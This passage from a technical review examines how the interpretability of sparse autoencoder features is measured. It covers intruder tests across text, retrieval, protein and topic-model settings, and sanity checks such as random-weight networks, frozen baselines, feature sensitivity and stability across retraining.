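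The paper makes a theoretical case for measuring interpretability and reports no new intruder test. Its examples of the test use single words as items, as in "one, two, three, elephant". Klindt and colleagues note that nobody knows a network's true features, so nobody can check directly whether a sparse code has found them. They assume that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture of several, as a neuron that responds to elephants is easier to interpret than one that responds to elephants and balls. Under this assumption, a code's average interpretability is highest when each unit matches one true feature. The order of the units is arbitrary and does not affect the average.

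The assumption holds for elephants and balls but not for every mixture. A unit that sums a dog feature and a cat feature responds to pets, and a judge would find its intruders as easily as those of either feature alone. A high score can therefore rule out mixtures of unrelated things, but it can't show that a code's features are as fine-grained as the network's.

### Four passages and an intruder

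Paulo and Belrose trained four SAEs on SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, each on a different layer. Each SAE keeps only the 32 largest feature activations for any token. To make a question, they chose one of a feature's ten activation deciles at random and drew four 32-token passages from it. The intruder is a fifth passage that activates some other feature but not the one under test. The judge sees the five passages in a numbered list and gives the number of the intruder, so guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time.

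Paulo and Belrose marked the activating tokens in the four genuine passages. Without marks, a judge could not tell which part of a passage matters, and they found that many features are active on several tokens in a passage. They marked tokens in the intruder too, since a judge could otherwise identify it by its lack of marks. The program picks these tokens at random and marks as many as the genuine passages have on average, rounded down.

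The authors served as the human judges. They answered about 10 to 20 questions for each of 56 features, without knowing which decile the passages came from. They shuffled the features because a judge who sees the same feature several times in a row can use what they learned from earlier questions.

Human accuracy averaged 65 per cent over all deciles and 78 per cent on the highest ones. A third of the features scored above 80 per cent and one in seven scored below 30 per cent. The scores for single features are rough, since a meaningless feature would reach 30 per cent by chance about one time in three with 10 questions and one time in five with 20. The share of meaningless features could therefore be somewhat higher than one in seven.

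Paulo and Belrose then gave questions about the same 56 features to several language models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came closest to the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Because there were so few human answers per feature, even a perfect judge probably could not have exceeded about 0.9. People mostly scored higher than Claude, which suggests that Claude was not succeeding through patterns too obscure for people to notice. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, found only 27 per cent of the intruders, so a low score from a model may reflect a weak judge rather than an uninterpretable feature.

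They also compared the human intruder scores with other automatic scores for the same features:

| Automatic score | Correlation with human intruder accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intruder test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Embedding score | 0.48 |

(The 0.84 is an ordinary correlation, calculated on scores instead of ranks.) The low figure for detection matters because detection is a standard measure in SAEBench. Detection and the intruder test clearly rank features differently, but that doesn't prove detection is the worse measure of interpretability, since Claude had the advantage of taking the same test as the people. Fuzzing may come closer to the intruder test because both mark tokens, while detection shows the judge only the plain passage.

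### Limits of the human result

The judges knew the purpose of the test and had long experience with SAE features, so a crowd worker would probably score lower. A second person answered three to five questions for each of 40 features, and the two people's scores correlated at 0.87. A correlation this high from so few questions suggests that both people answered the same ones. It is good evidence that two experts agree on what the intruder is, but it does little to show whether the features would get the same scores on new questions.

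SmolLM2 is also tiny by current standards. A test of 56 of its features doesn't show what share of the millions of features in a large model's SAE would be understandable to a person.

The random marks in the intruder are another possible weakness. A real feature might mark every adjective or the last word of every name, whereas random marks fall anywhere, including on fragments of words. A judge could reject the passage with senseless marks without working out what the other four have in common. Some features scored near chance, so this cue can't have helped much with every feature, but Paulo and Belrose did not measure its effect. They also did not test neurons or random directions, so the 65 per cent result shows that many SAE features are recognisable, but not that they are more recognisable than either of these.

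### What happens at weak activations

Because each question uses a single decile of activation strength, the test can show how interpretability changes with that strength. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower in the weakest decile than in the strongest, but still well above chance. The features that scored best overall stayed above 75 per cent in every decile. At least for the best features in this model, this answers part of the old objection to judging dimensions by their top examples.

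A feature could be recognisable at every strength and still mean different things when strong and when weak. To check this, Paulo and Belrose changed the test so that all five passages activated the feature, with four from one decile of activation strength and the intruder from another. If a feature only marks a concept as present or absent, its deciles should look alike and the judge should do no better than chance. If it measures a degree, such as how positive a review is, distant deciles should be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones, and swapping the decile that supplies the four passages with the one that supplies the intruder should make no difference.

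The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, gave a lopsided result:

| Four passages from | Intruder from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| the strongest decile | the weakest decile | 51% |
| a weak decile | a strong decile | about 13% |
| guessing | | 20% |

Paulo and Belrose use the 51 per cent result to reject the idea that most of these features are simple on/off markers of a single concept. They also found no clear sign that the features measure how strongly a concept is present, because the result depends so much on which decile is in the majority.

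A likely explanation is that strong examples resemble one another, while weak examples vary. A weak passage then stands out among four strong ones. Among four weak passages, a strong one may look like the clearest case of whatever they share, so the judge picks one of the weak passages instead, which would account for accuracy below chance. But the passages might differ only in their marked tokens. A hypothetical feature for round shapes could be strongest on "circular" and weaker on "round", which would separate the deciles without any change in meaning.

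Peng and colleagues' standard is that all of a feature's values correspond to one concept. The experiment comes closer to checking this than any word-intrusion test does. Many features that pass the ordinary intruder test might not meet that standard.

### Scoring with an embedding instead of a judge

Paulo and Belrose also tried a cheaper score that needs no large language model. A small model with 22 million parameters turns each passage into a single embedding. The program takes a new passage q that activates the feature and compares it with a set of active passages and a set of inactive ones:

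Δ = average cos(q, active passages) − average cos(q, inactive passages).

If the active passages share a theme, q should be closer to them and Δ should be positive. The program repeats this for an inactive passage with the two sets swapped, then combines the results for many passages into an AUC, where 0.5 is chance level.

This is close to DistRatio, but it takes the distances from a separate model and so avoids most of that score's circularity. It still did poorly, correlating with human accuracy at only 0.48. Its AUC for telling one decile from another was close to 0.5, except for the strongest decile, where it reached 0.64 to 0.70. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the small model, which compares whole passages and probably cannot interpret the marks around the active tokens.

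Scores of this kind have a deeper problem, which Klindt and colleagues illustrate with the list "apple, orange, android". The intruder is "android" if the theme is fruit and "orange" if the theme is operating systems, so a fixed distance between "apple" and "orange" can't be right for both themes. People presumably use the whole list to work out which theme applies, which a score built from pairs of items can't capture.

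### Passages in a search system

Search systems offer another kind of item. A dense retrieval model represents each query and each passage as one embedding, and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025; not the Park and colleagues who rotated word vectors in 2017) trained SAEs on such embeddings, using 8.8 million web passages and half a million queries. The retrieval model, SimLM, produces 768 numbers per text, which the SAEs expand to 24,576 features.

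For their "latent intrusion test", the researchers took the nine passages that activate a feature most strongly and added a random passage that does not activate it. GPT-4.1 mini, the only judge, had to pick the odd one out of the ten. The passages are unmarked because an embedding feature applies to the whole passage. The researchers tested SAEs that keep different numbers of features per text and the original dimensions of the SimLM embedding.

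| What they tested | Active features per text | Intruder accuracy | Corrected for chance | Search quality, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 32 | 85.9% | 0.84 | 80% |
| SAE | 48 | 82.9% | 0.81 | 83% |
| SAE | 64 | 80.8% | 0.79 | 84% |
| SAE | 128 | 76.4% | 0.74 | 90% |
| Original dimensions | 768 | 46% | 0.40 | 100% |

The last column shows how well searches work with embeddings rebuilt from the features, measured by how high the right passage ranks in the top ten. As with sparse word vectors, using fewer active features made each one easier to recognise but lost more information.

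GPT-4.1 mini found the intruder 46 per cent of the time for the original dimensions, more than four times as often as it would by guessing. This is surprisingly high, because Park and colleagues argue that these dimensions should have no special meaning, for the same reason as those of a dense word embedding. The size of the collection may explain some of the result, since the nine passages furthest along any direction, out of 8.8 million, may well include several on the same subject. If so, the same effect also raises the score for the SAE's features, and only the difference between the two scores is evidence for the SAE.

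The test is also easy in other ways. It uses only the strongest examples, and a random web passage seldom resembles them closely. A feature could therefore pass while covering two subjects. For example, GPT-4.1 mini described one of SimLM's features as "Dual focus on bearded dragons and human beards". A judge given nine passages about bearded dragons or human beards could easily reject one about pizza. Word-intrusion tests could not have detected that such a feature covers two subjects, since "beard" is a single item in a list of words.

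People took part only in a test of the descriptions. Six graduate students who were not authors saw the descriptions and strengths of the features active in a passage, and had to pick that passage out of ten. They were right 94.3 per cent of the time across 600 passages. This shows that the descriptions are informative together, but one specific description is often enough to identify a passage. For example, the description "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" would identify a passage about prices in the 1960s even if the other descriptions were vague.

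### Stretches of a protein

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the intruder test to SAE features from a middle layer of Boltz-1, a model that predicts how a protein's chain of amino acids folds. They separate three questions that an explanation score combines: whether a feature's examples share a pattern, whether someone can describe the pattern, and whether predictions based on the description are correct. The intruder test addresses only the first question.

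Each item in their test is a stretch of 33 residues around the point where a feature is most active. As in Paulo and Belrose's test, four stretches come from one activation decile and the fifth is an intruder. The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and no people took the test. For each stretch, the model receives the residues with the active ones marked, the protein's name, and up to five notes from a public database about nearby residues.

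Jedryszek and Crook measured the problem with random marks. Their genuine stretches are centred on the feature's peak, so the middle residue is always marked, which is rarely true when the marks are random. A program that saw only the positions of the marks could find 80.4 per cent of the intruders made that way. The researchers therefore copied the intruder's marks from another genuine example of the feature, and the program's accuracy fell to 20.4 per cent, about the level of guessing. The 80.4 per cent figure can't be applied to Paulo and Belrose's test, because it depends on where the windows are centred, but it shows that layout alone can reveal most of the intruders in a test.

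They tested 141 features, chosen from those that are active fairly rarely, with 5,640 questions in all.

| Criterion | Features that meet it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy significantly above chance (p < 0.05) | 61 of 141 (43%) |
| Accuracy of at least 50 per cent | 17 of 141 (12%) |

Chance alone would put at most about seven features in the first row, so several dozen of the 61 have examples with a pattern that the judge could detect. But the criterion is lenient, since a feature with 42 questions, the typical number, needs only 14 right answers. Jedryszek and Crook base all their conclusions on the stricter criterion. Average accuracy was 34.3 per cent, or 0.18 after correction for chance.

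Claude mostly detected which kind of amino acid was marked. A simple rule that compares the marked amino acids and uses no other information about proteins found 36.3 per cent of the intruders, slightly more than Claude, and 16 of the 17 features that passed with Claude also passed with the rule. In 150 questions, the intruder's marks happened to fall mostly on the same amino acid as those of the genuine stretches, and Claude's accuracy was 15.3 per cent, no better than guessing. The prompt had told Claude to consider the amino acid first, which probably made it rely on this cue more. The 2012 item with "quickly" among the parts of a house can also be solved from a superficial difference.

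Some of the 17 features do follow something subtler. Jedryszek and Crook had a language model describe each feature separately, then checked the descriptions against databases. Of 16 descriptions that named a testable context, such as a site that binds zinc, 11 held up. One feature is active on the amino acid histidine, but only on a tiny fraction of the histidines in the data, including nine of the 23 in a three-residue motif found in enzymes called kinases. This feature passed the intruder test, but the test could not have shown what makes it interesting. A feature for zinc-binding sites failed the test, with an accuracy of 42 per cent, although the database check supported its description.

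The researchers also tested whether features that reappear in SAEs trained from other random starting points are easier to interpret. Nine of the 17 most stable features passed the intruder test, compared with eight of the other 124. But four of the five features linked to functional sites, such as zinc-binding sites, were not stable. An unstable feature can therefore correspond to something real, and the same may be true of SPINE's dimensions, which also had poor stability.

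A low score can also come from the test's software. Jedryszek and Crook tested the judge on 20 features that they knew to track a single amino acid. They first allowed it only 16 tokens for its answer, and it scored 17 per cent. With 512 tokens, enough to reason before answering, it scored 97 per cent on the same features. Without those known cases, they write, the first result would have looked like proof that the features were uninterpretable.

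### SAE features as topics

The intruder test began with topic models, and one recent paper argues that an SAE is a topic model. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, imagine that a document's embedding x is the sum of many small contributions plus some random noise. Each contribution points in the direction of one topic. The task is to find the most probable strengths z of the topics, given x. If large total strengths are exponentially less likely than small ones and all mixtures of topics are equally likely, the answer is the z that minimises

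(1/2σ²) ‖x − zD‖² + β Σz, with z ≥ 0,

where the rows of D are the topic directions, σ² is the variance of the noise, and β sets how quickly large totals become unlikely. Multiplying by 2σ² gives the sparse-coding objective that SAEs and sparse word embeddings share, with a penalty weight λ of 2σ²β. The match is not exact, because one step of the derivation assumes that a certain parameter is large and a later step sets it to 1. Girrbach and Akata conclude that SAE features are themes that combine to make up an embedding, and that one should not expect them to work as levers for steering a model.

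They measured intrusion and coherence, both with the language model Phi-4. For the intruder test, they mixed five of a topic's top 20 words with one word from another topic, so a random guess is right one time in six. For coherence, Phi-4 rated how well the top 20 words belong together, from 0 to 100. The items are single words again, even for images, because the researchers linked each feature to words from captions.

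These scores describe topics made by merging SAE features, not single features. Girrbach and Akata merged each SAE's 3,072 features into between 50 and 500 topics by grouping features with similar words, using word2vec or GloVe vectors to judge similarity where these were available. This grouping favours coherent word lists. The table shows averages over five text collections and three image collections. NSTM is one of eight other topic models compared.

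| Model | Data | Intruder accuracy | Corrected for chance | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, 50 topics | text | 54.3% | 0.45 | 77 |
| SAE, 500 topics | text | 40.5% | 0.29 | 71 |
| SAE, 50 topics | images | 42.6% | 0.31 | 85 |
| SAE, 500 topics | images | 36.5% | 0.24 | 84 |
| NSTM, 500 topics | images | 18.5% | 0.02 | 70 |

The SAE topics beat all eight rivals on both measures, for text and for images, though by only 0.3 points in the intruder test with 50 image topics. Image topics got higher ratings than text topics, but their intruders were harder to find. NSTM got a respectable rating, yet the judge did little better than guessing when looking for its intruders. NSTM also had the least varied topics of all the models at that size, so a word from one topic probably fitted well into another. In 2009, Chang and colleagues gave the same explanation for the poor results of correlated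 topics. The judge rates each list on its own, so the ratings cannot reveal this overlap.

### The two protocols side by side

The new tests keep the basic design of the word-intrusion test but change almost every detail.

| | Word tests, 2012 to 2018 | Paulo and Belrose | Park and colleagues | Jedryszek and Crook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | four or five words and an intruder | four passages of 32 tokens and an intruder | nine passages and an intruder | four stretches of 33 residues and an intruder |
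| Context | none | text around the marked tokens | the whole passage, without marks | nearby residues, protein name, database notes |
| Activation range | the very highest words | all ten deciles, one per question | the nine strongest passages | one decile per question, strong or weak |
| Intruder | low on this dimension, high on another | inactive here, active for another feature, random marks | a random inactive passage | the peak of another feature, with copied marks |
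| Judges | three people per question | the authors, and language models | one language model | one language model |
| Sampling | all dimensions, a random sample, or those with the highest variance | 56 features from four layers | features from SAEs with four levels of sparsity | 141 rarely active features from one layer |
| Baseline | dense vectors | none | the original dimensions | rules that see only the marks or the amino acids |

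The meaning of a score depends most on the range of activations from which the test draws its examples. An average dimension of the 1,000-dimension NNSE model had 1,818 active words, so its top decile would contain about 182, but the word-intrusion test used only the top five. Paulo and Belrose's score of 78 per cent for the highest deciles therefore includes examples that a word-intrusion test would never have shown, and their score of 65 per cent includes the examples with the weakest activations.

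Correcting for chance puts the scores on one scale:

| Test | Judge | Accuracy | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSE, 300 dimensions | people, majority of three | 92.33% | 0.91 |
| SPINE from word2vec | people, majority of three | 74.83% | 0.69 |
| SAE features of SmolLM2, highest deciles | people, single answers | 78% | 0.73 |
| SAE features of SmolLM2, all deciles | people, single answers | 65% | 0.56 |
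| SAE features of SimLM, 32 active | language model | 85.9% | 0.84 |
| SAE features of Boltz-1 | language model | 34.3% | 0.18 |

On this scale, people recognised the SAE features of SmolLM2 about as well as SPINE's word dimensions and less well than NNSE's. The comparison is rough because the protocols differed and nobody has measured how much each difference changed the scores. Majority voting raised the word scores. The wider range of activation lowered the SAE scores, while expert judges, and perhaps the random marks, raised them.

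Context could make the intruder easier or harder to find. A passage shows which sense of a word is meant, so a judge needs less outside knowledge than with a list of words. But passages can differ in subject, style, format and grammar as well as in the marked tokens, and these other differences can lead the judge to pick the intruder for the wrong reason or to pick the wrong passage.

A comparison within one experiment avoids most of these problems, because the same judges answer the same kind of question about both sets of dimensions. On the corrected scale, the gain over dense dimensions was 0.55 for NNSE, 0.61 for SPINE and 0.44 for the SAE for SimLM, though a language model was the only judge for the SAE. Paulo and Belrose's study has the best human evidence for SAE features of a language model, but it did not test the model's neurons, so it has no comparable gain.

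## 2025 and 2026: controls that test what a high score shows

A feature can be easy to recognise without reflecting anything a language model has learned. For example, a feature active only on the word "the" would do well in detection and intruder tests, yet anyone could build one from a list of tokens. Since 2025, researchers have tested SAEs that could have learned little about a trained model, to see how much lower they score. Others have looked for faults that a good score can hide, such as a feature that misses half the passages it seems to cover.

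### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, both trained and with random weights. In one random version, they redrew every weight while keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. In a second, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that enter the model for each token. A third used the model's weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared.

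They scored 100 features per SAE by fuzzing, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was clearer in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had also found higher scores for a trained one-layer model than for a random one, and an earlier study of chess-playing models had found that SAEs extract much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The overlap therefore doesn't occur in every model, but it does appear in the larger ones, which people most want to understand.

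A random network still receives real text. The same token always enters with the same vector, even if that vector is random, and each layer only adds its output to the running total. The token's vector probably stays recognisable in later layers, so an SAE can learn a feature for it. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, since most concepts are rare, and that random layers preserve or increase this sparsity. They use toy models to show that both are possible, but leave open which one explains the result.

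They did find a difference in how a feature's activation spreads over tokens, which they measured using entropy. A feature that is active on one token has an entropy of zero, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way, so their features mostly responded to one token or a few. The descriptions of these features do predict where they are active, so their fuzzing scores are accurate, but a high score can't show that a feature came from the model's training.

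### Freezing half of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and restricted the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. They built three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Only the encoder learns.
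- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions that can move during training, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- The frozen encoder has random weights, so each feature's activity depends on a random projection of the input. Training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

Their main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features per SAE and 500 million tokens of training text. They measured interpretability with detection on 200 features per SAE, using 100 passages per feature, half of which activate it. In the probing test, a classifier uses only the one feature that best separates, for example, positive reviews from negative ones, and random guessing scores 0.5. The editing test replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan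 but still gives French as its language, and the score averages these two kinds of success.

The abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one. The full results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, with about 160 active features per token, are more mixed:

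| SAE | Interpretability | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.90 | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.88 | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | – | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | about 30% of features above 0.7 | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison with two SAE designs on three model layers, training each SAE three times. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and in 20 of 30 on editing. The gap was not significant in the other 19 of the 60 comparisons, which is nearly a third, although they write that it is about a quarter. With only three runs per SAE, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance,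 so these results aren't evidence that the SAEs are equal.

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline, but it is not purely random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random starting direction having a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature is below 1 in 10³¹⁵, and conclude that this decoder cannot represent the model's features. But a trained direction can strongly resemble a feature without reaching a cosine of 0.8. For example, adding 0.8 times the starting direction to 0.6 times a feature direction at right angles to it gives a direction of length 1 that has a cosine of 0.8 with its start and 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong resemblance. The table below adds this calculation to their results for stricter limits.

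| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest cosine with a feature at right angles to the start | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (fully trained) | 1 | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 73% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 69% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 43% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

(The last row uses directions drawn evenly from all possible ones, as the soft-frozen runs do. The frozen decoder in the previous table uses directions that imitate the spread of real activations, which raises the explained variance to 57 per cent.)

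Allowing even a little movement restores most of the reconstruction and editing performance. Single-feature probing performance hardly depends on how much movement is allowed. Korznikov and colleagues convincingly attribute this to chance, since among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept.

For interpretability, the encoder matters more than the decoder, because detection tests when a feature is active. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so the soft-frozen score of 0.88 shows that a feature can be readable even if its direction is only partly learned, but not that random activation patterns are readable. The frozen-encoder baseline tests that, and it scored much lower. Still, about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so a few readable features are weak evidence that an SAE has learned something.

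The editing scores also need to be compared with the score of an SAE that learned nothing. At one layer of Llama-3-8B, an SAE with a frozen decoder failed to train, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.5 on probing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE, presumably because an edit that changes nothing gets a perfect score for leaving other facts alone. The trained SAE beat it by only 0.04, so it means little that the baselines come close to the trained SAE at that layer.

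Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and comparing the design with them on each measure separately. The evidence supports this advice better than it supports the claim that random baselines match trained SAEs.

### Recovering features that are known in advance

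Nobody knows a real model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations. Each was a weighted sum of about 20 features drawn from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. They gave four SAE designs the correct feature count and sparsity.

When all features were equally common, TopK, an SAE that keeps exactly the k largest values for each input, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs then explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent.

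The recovered features were almost all among the most common. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7 to 9 per cent of features account for about 50 to 59 per cent of all feature activity. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance while missing most of the features, because missing the rare ones adds little to the total error.

The artificial data are unusually crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with one for every 14 in the Gemma SAEs. The features are also independent of one another, unlike those of real text. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions. But on Gemma, TopK's frozen baselines were about as competitive as those of other designs, so success on artificial data may not carry over to real models. The experiment does show that an SAE can reconstruct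 its input well while finding few of the true features, even when it has the right size and sparsity.

### Passages that a feature misses

A feature's active examples can all concern watermelons even if the feature fails to activate on half of the passages about watermelons. Detection rarely reveals this. If one passage in 1,000 mentions watermelons and the feature misses half of them, a random set of 50 inactive passages has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of including a missed one. An intruder test has the same weakness, since its genuine items all come from passages that activate the feature.

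In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often a feature activates on text similar to its known activating examples, which the other tests leave out. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate a feature and asked it to write ten new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. They did not give the model a written description of the feature, because one that was too broad would lead it to write passages outside what the feature covers.

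Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million, trained on Gemma-2-2B, and could test 2,061. The others were too rare, or stopped being active when the researchers shortened their passages. Most of the tested features had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 with a detection score of at least 0.9, 82 (6 per cent) responded to half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 (2 per cent) to a fifth or fewer. These are small shares, although the researchers write that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity. Some of the 82 may also have scored low by chance, because each feature was tested on only ten passages. A feature that responds to 70 per cent of such passages would respond to five or fewer out of ten about 15 per cent of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23.

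The low scores could instead mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check, people compared new passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. Of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their feature, they rated 79 per cent as indistinguishable from the real examples. They gave the same rating to 83 per cent of 24 genuine passages. The features therefore failed to activate on text that people considered equally suitable.

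One known cause is feature absorption. If an SAE has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the sparsity penalty favours activating only the algebra feature on a passage about algebra. The mathematics feature then misses that passage, which no reader would guess from the feature's examples. This is consistent with the study's finding that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider, since wider SAEs have more specific features. But the filters excluded 51 per cent of features in SAEs with 65,000 features and 79 per cent in those with a million, so the comparison covers a smaller share of the larger dictionaries.

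### Matching features to concepts that people have labelled

Researchers can use human-labeled images to test features without a description or a language-model judge. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares SAE features with labels such as "striped belly" in photographs of birds. The SAEs take whole-image embeddings from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2.

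They treat each feature as either active or inactive on an image and use the F1 score to measure how well it matches a label. Because an SAE may split one concept across several features, they build a small group of features for each label. They pick the best-matching feature, remove the images it already covers, pick the best match for the remaining images, and stop when the group's F1 no longer improves. Suppose four images show a striped belly. Feature A is active on the first two, and feature B is active on the other two and on one image without stripes. Separately, they score 0.67 and 0.57, but as a group they score 0.89.

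Searching a large dictionary for the best match produces good matches by chance, as the SEMCAT study found with random word vectors. Klotz and colleagues therefore run the same search on an untrained SAE of the same size and subtract its score from the trained SAE's score.

A match can still be a coincidence, for example if striped birds tend to appear among reeds and the feature responds to reeds. The researchers created pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or striped belly. When the belly changes from solid to striped, the features matched to stripes should switch on and those matched to a solid belly should switch off. Yun and colleagues did something similar in 2021 by editing the adjectives in a passage, but only for one factor.

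Klotz and colleagues report that only two of the measures they evaluated, their matching score and their image-pair score, reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. This addresses the problem that Heap and colleagues found, although an untrained SAE is an easier baseline to beat than one with a trained encoder or decoder. Klotz and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries matched the labels better but often responded less reliably to the edited images, so they recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Their method needs a list of concepts in advance, so a feature gets no credit for a concept that nobody has labelled.

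### The features with the largest share of activation

An average over features gives each one the same weight, however much it is used. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define a feature's dominance as its share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs:

dominance of feature i = average over x of zᵢ(x) / Σⱼ zⱼ(x).

They then test whether a written description explains the strength of a feature's activity as well as when it occurs. The judge sees three passages, one each from the feature's low, medium and high range, and must order them by how strongly the feature is active. Random guessing succeeds one time in six. On artificial features, the correct description scored higher than one with the high and middle levels swapped in all 80 cases with this test, but in at most 22 with yes-or-no scoring.

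Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge ordered the passages correctly 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 per cent for the rest. About 65 per cent of the SAEs showed lower accuracy for the dominant features. The gap reached 5 or 6 points for TopK and BatchTopK, but was small and reversed for two other designs. The overall effect is statistically clear but small, and a wrong order does not prove that a feature is polysemantic. A feature that responds only to the name "Socrates" could fail this test if its strength varies for no reason that a description could capture. In artificial SAEs with known concepts, the dominant features mixed concepts more often. This is better evidence because the scoring involved no language model.

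Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation. But dominance measures only activation within the SAE, and a strongly active feature may have little effect on the model's output.

They also found redundancy, which a test of single features cannot detect. Dominant features had more near-duplicates than other features, with a median of 1.64 times the average number of neighbours whose decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they were active 316 and 57 times but only seven times together, so someone reading only their examples would label them as different concepts. Yet their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74. When the researchers added each direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts, both made the word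 "aim" more likely, by similar amounts. The two features have nearly the same effect, so the model may be using them as a single concept.

### Interpretability and steering

High interpretability scores matter if readable features are also the useful ones, even when the scores reveal little about how the features arose. But Wang and colleagues compared 90 SAEs and found only a weak link between an SAE's interpretability and its usefulness for steering (Kendall's τ of about 0.30).

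Their steering score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, each from 0 to 2, for whether the output contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. An unreadable response therefore scores zero even if it is full of the concept. The correlation between interpretability and this score was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, 0.35 with 80, and 0.18 with 160 or 320. With 520 or 820 it was slightly negative. Each correlation is based on just 15 SAEs, and only the first is statistically significant.

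Averaged over these groups, the correlation is 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. Part of the overall 0.30 may therefore be due to sparser SAEs doing better on both measures. The correlation also differed by base model, at 0.46 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.22 for Gemma-2-2B. Among the five designs, only Gated SAEs had a negative correlation (−0.20), again from a small sample.

Wang and colleagues improved steering by an average of 52.5 per cent by choosing features according to how much amplifying them changed the model's next-token probabilities. For steering, measuring a feature's effect directly is thus a much better guide than how readable its examples are.

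### Features that return after retraining

A finding about a feature is hard to build on if the feature disappears when someone retrains the SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as returning in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. The average feature returned in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Many features returned in nearly all runs, a smaller group returned in almost none, and few fell in between.

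Stable features, which reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, had higher detection scores than unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5 per cent. This agrees with Jedryszek and Crook's result for proteins, where stable features did better in the intruder test. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent for unstable features and 32 per cent for stable ones. Removing unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

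The individual directions of unstable features changed from run to run, but as a group they occupied much the same part of the activation space each time, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs produce different axes within a shared region. This is the rotation problem of dense word embeddings on a smaller scale. An unstable feature may still have a readable description, but another run would divide the same region into different features.

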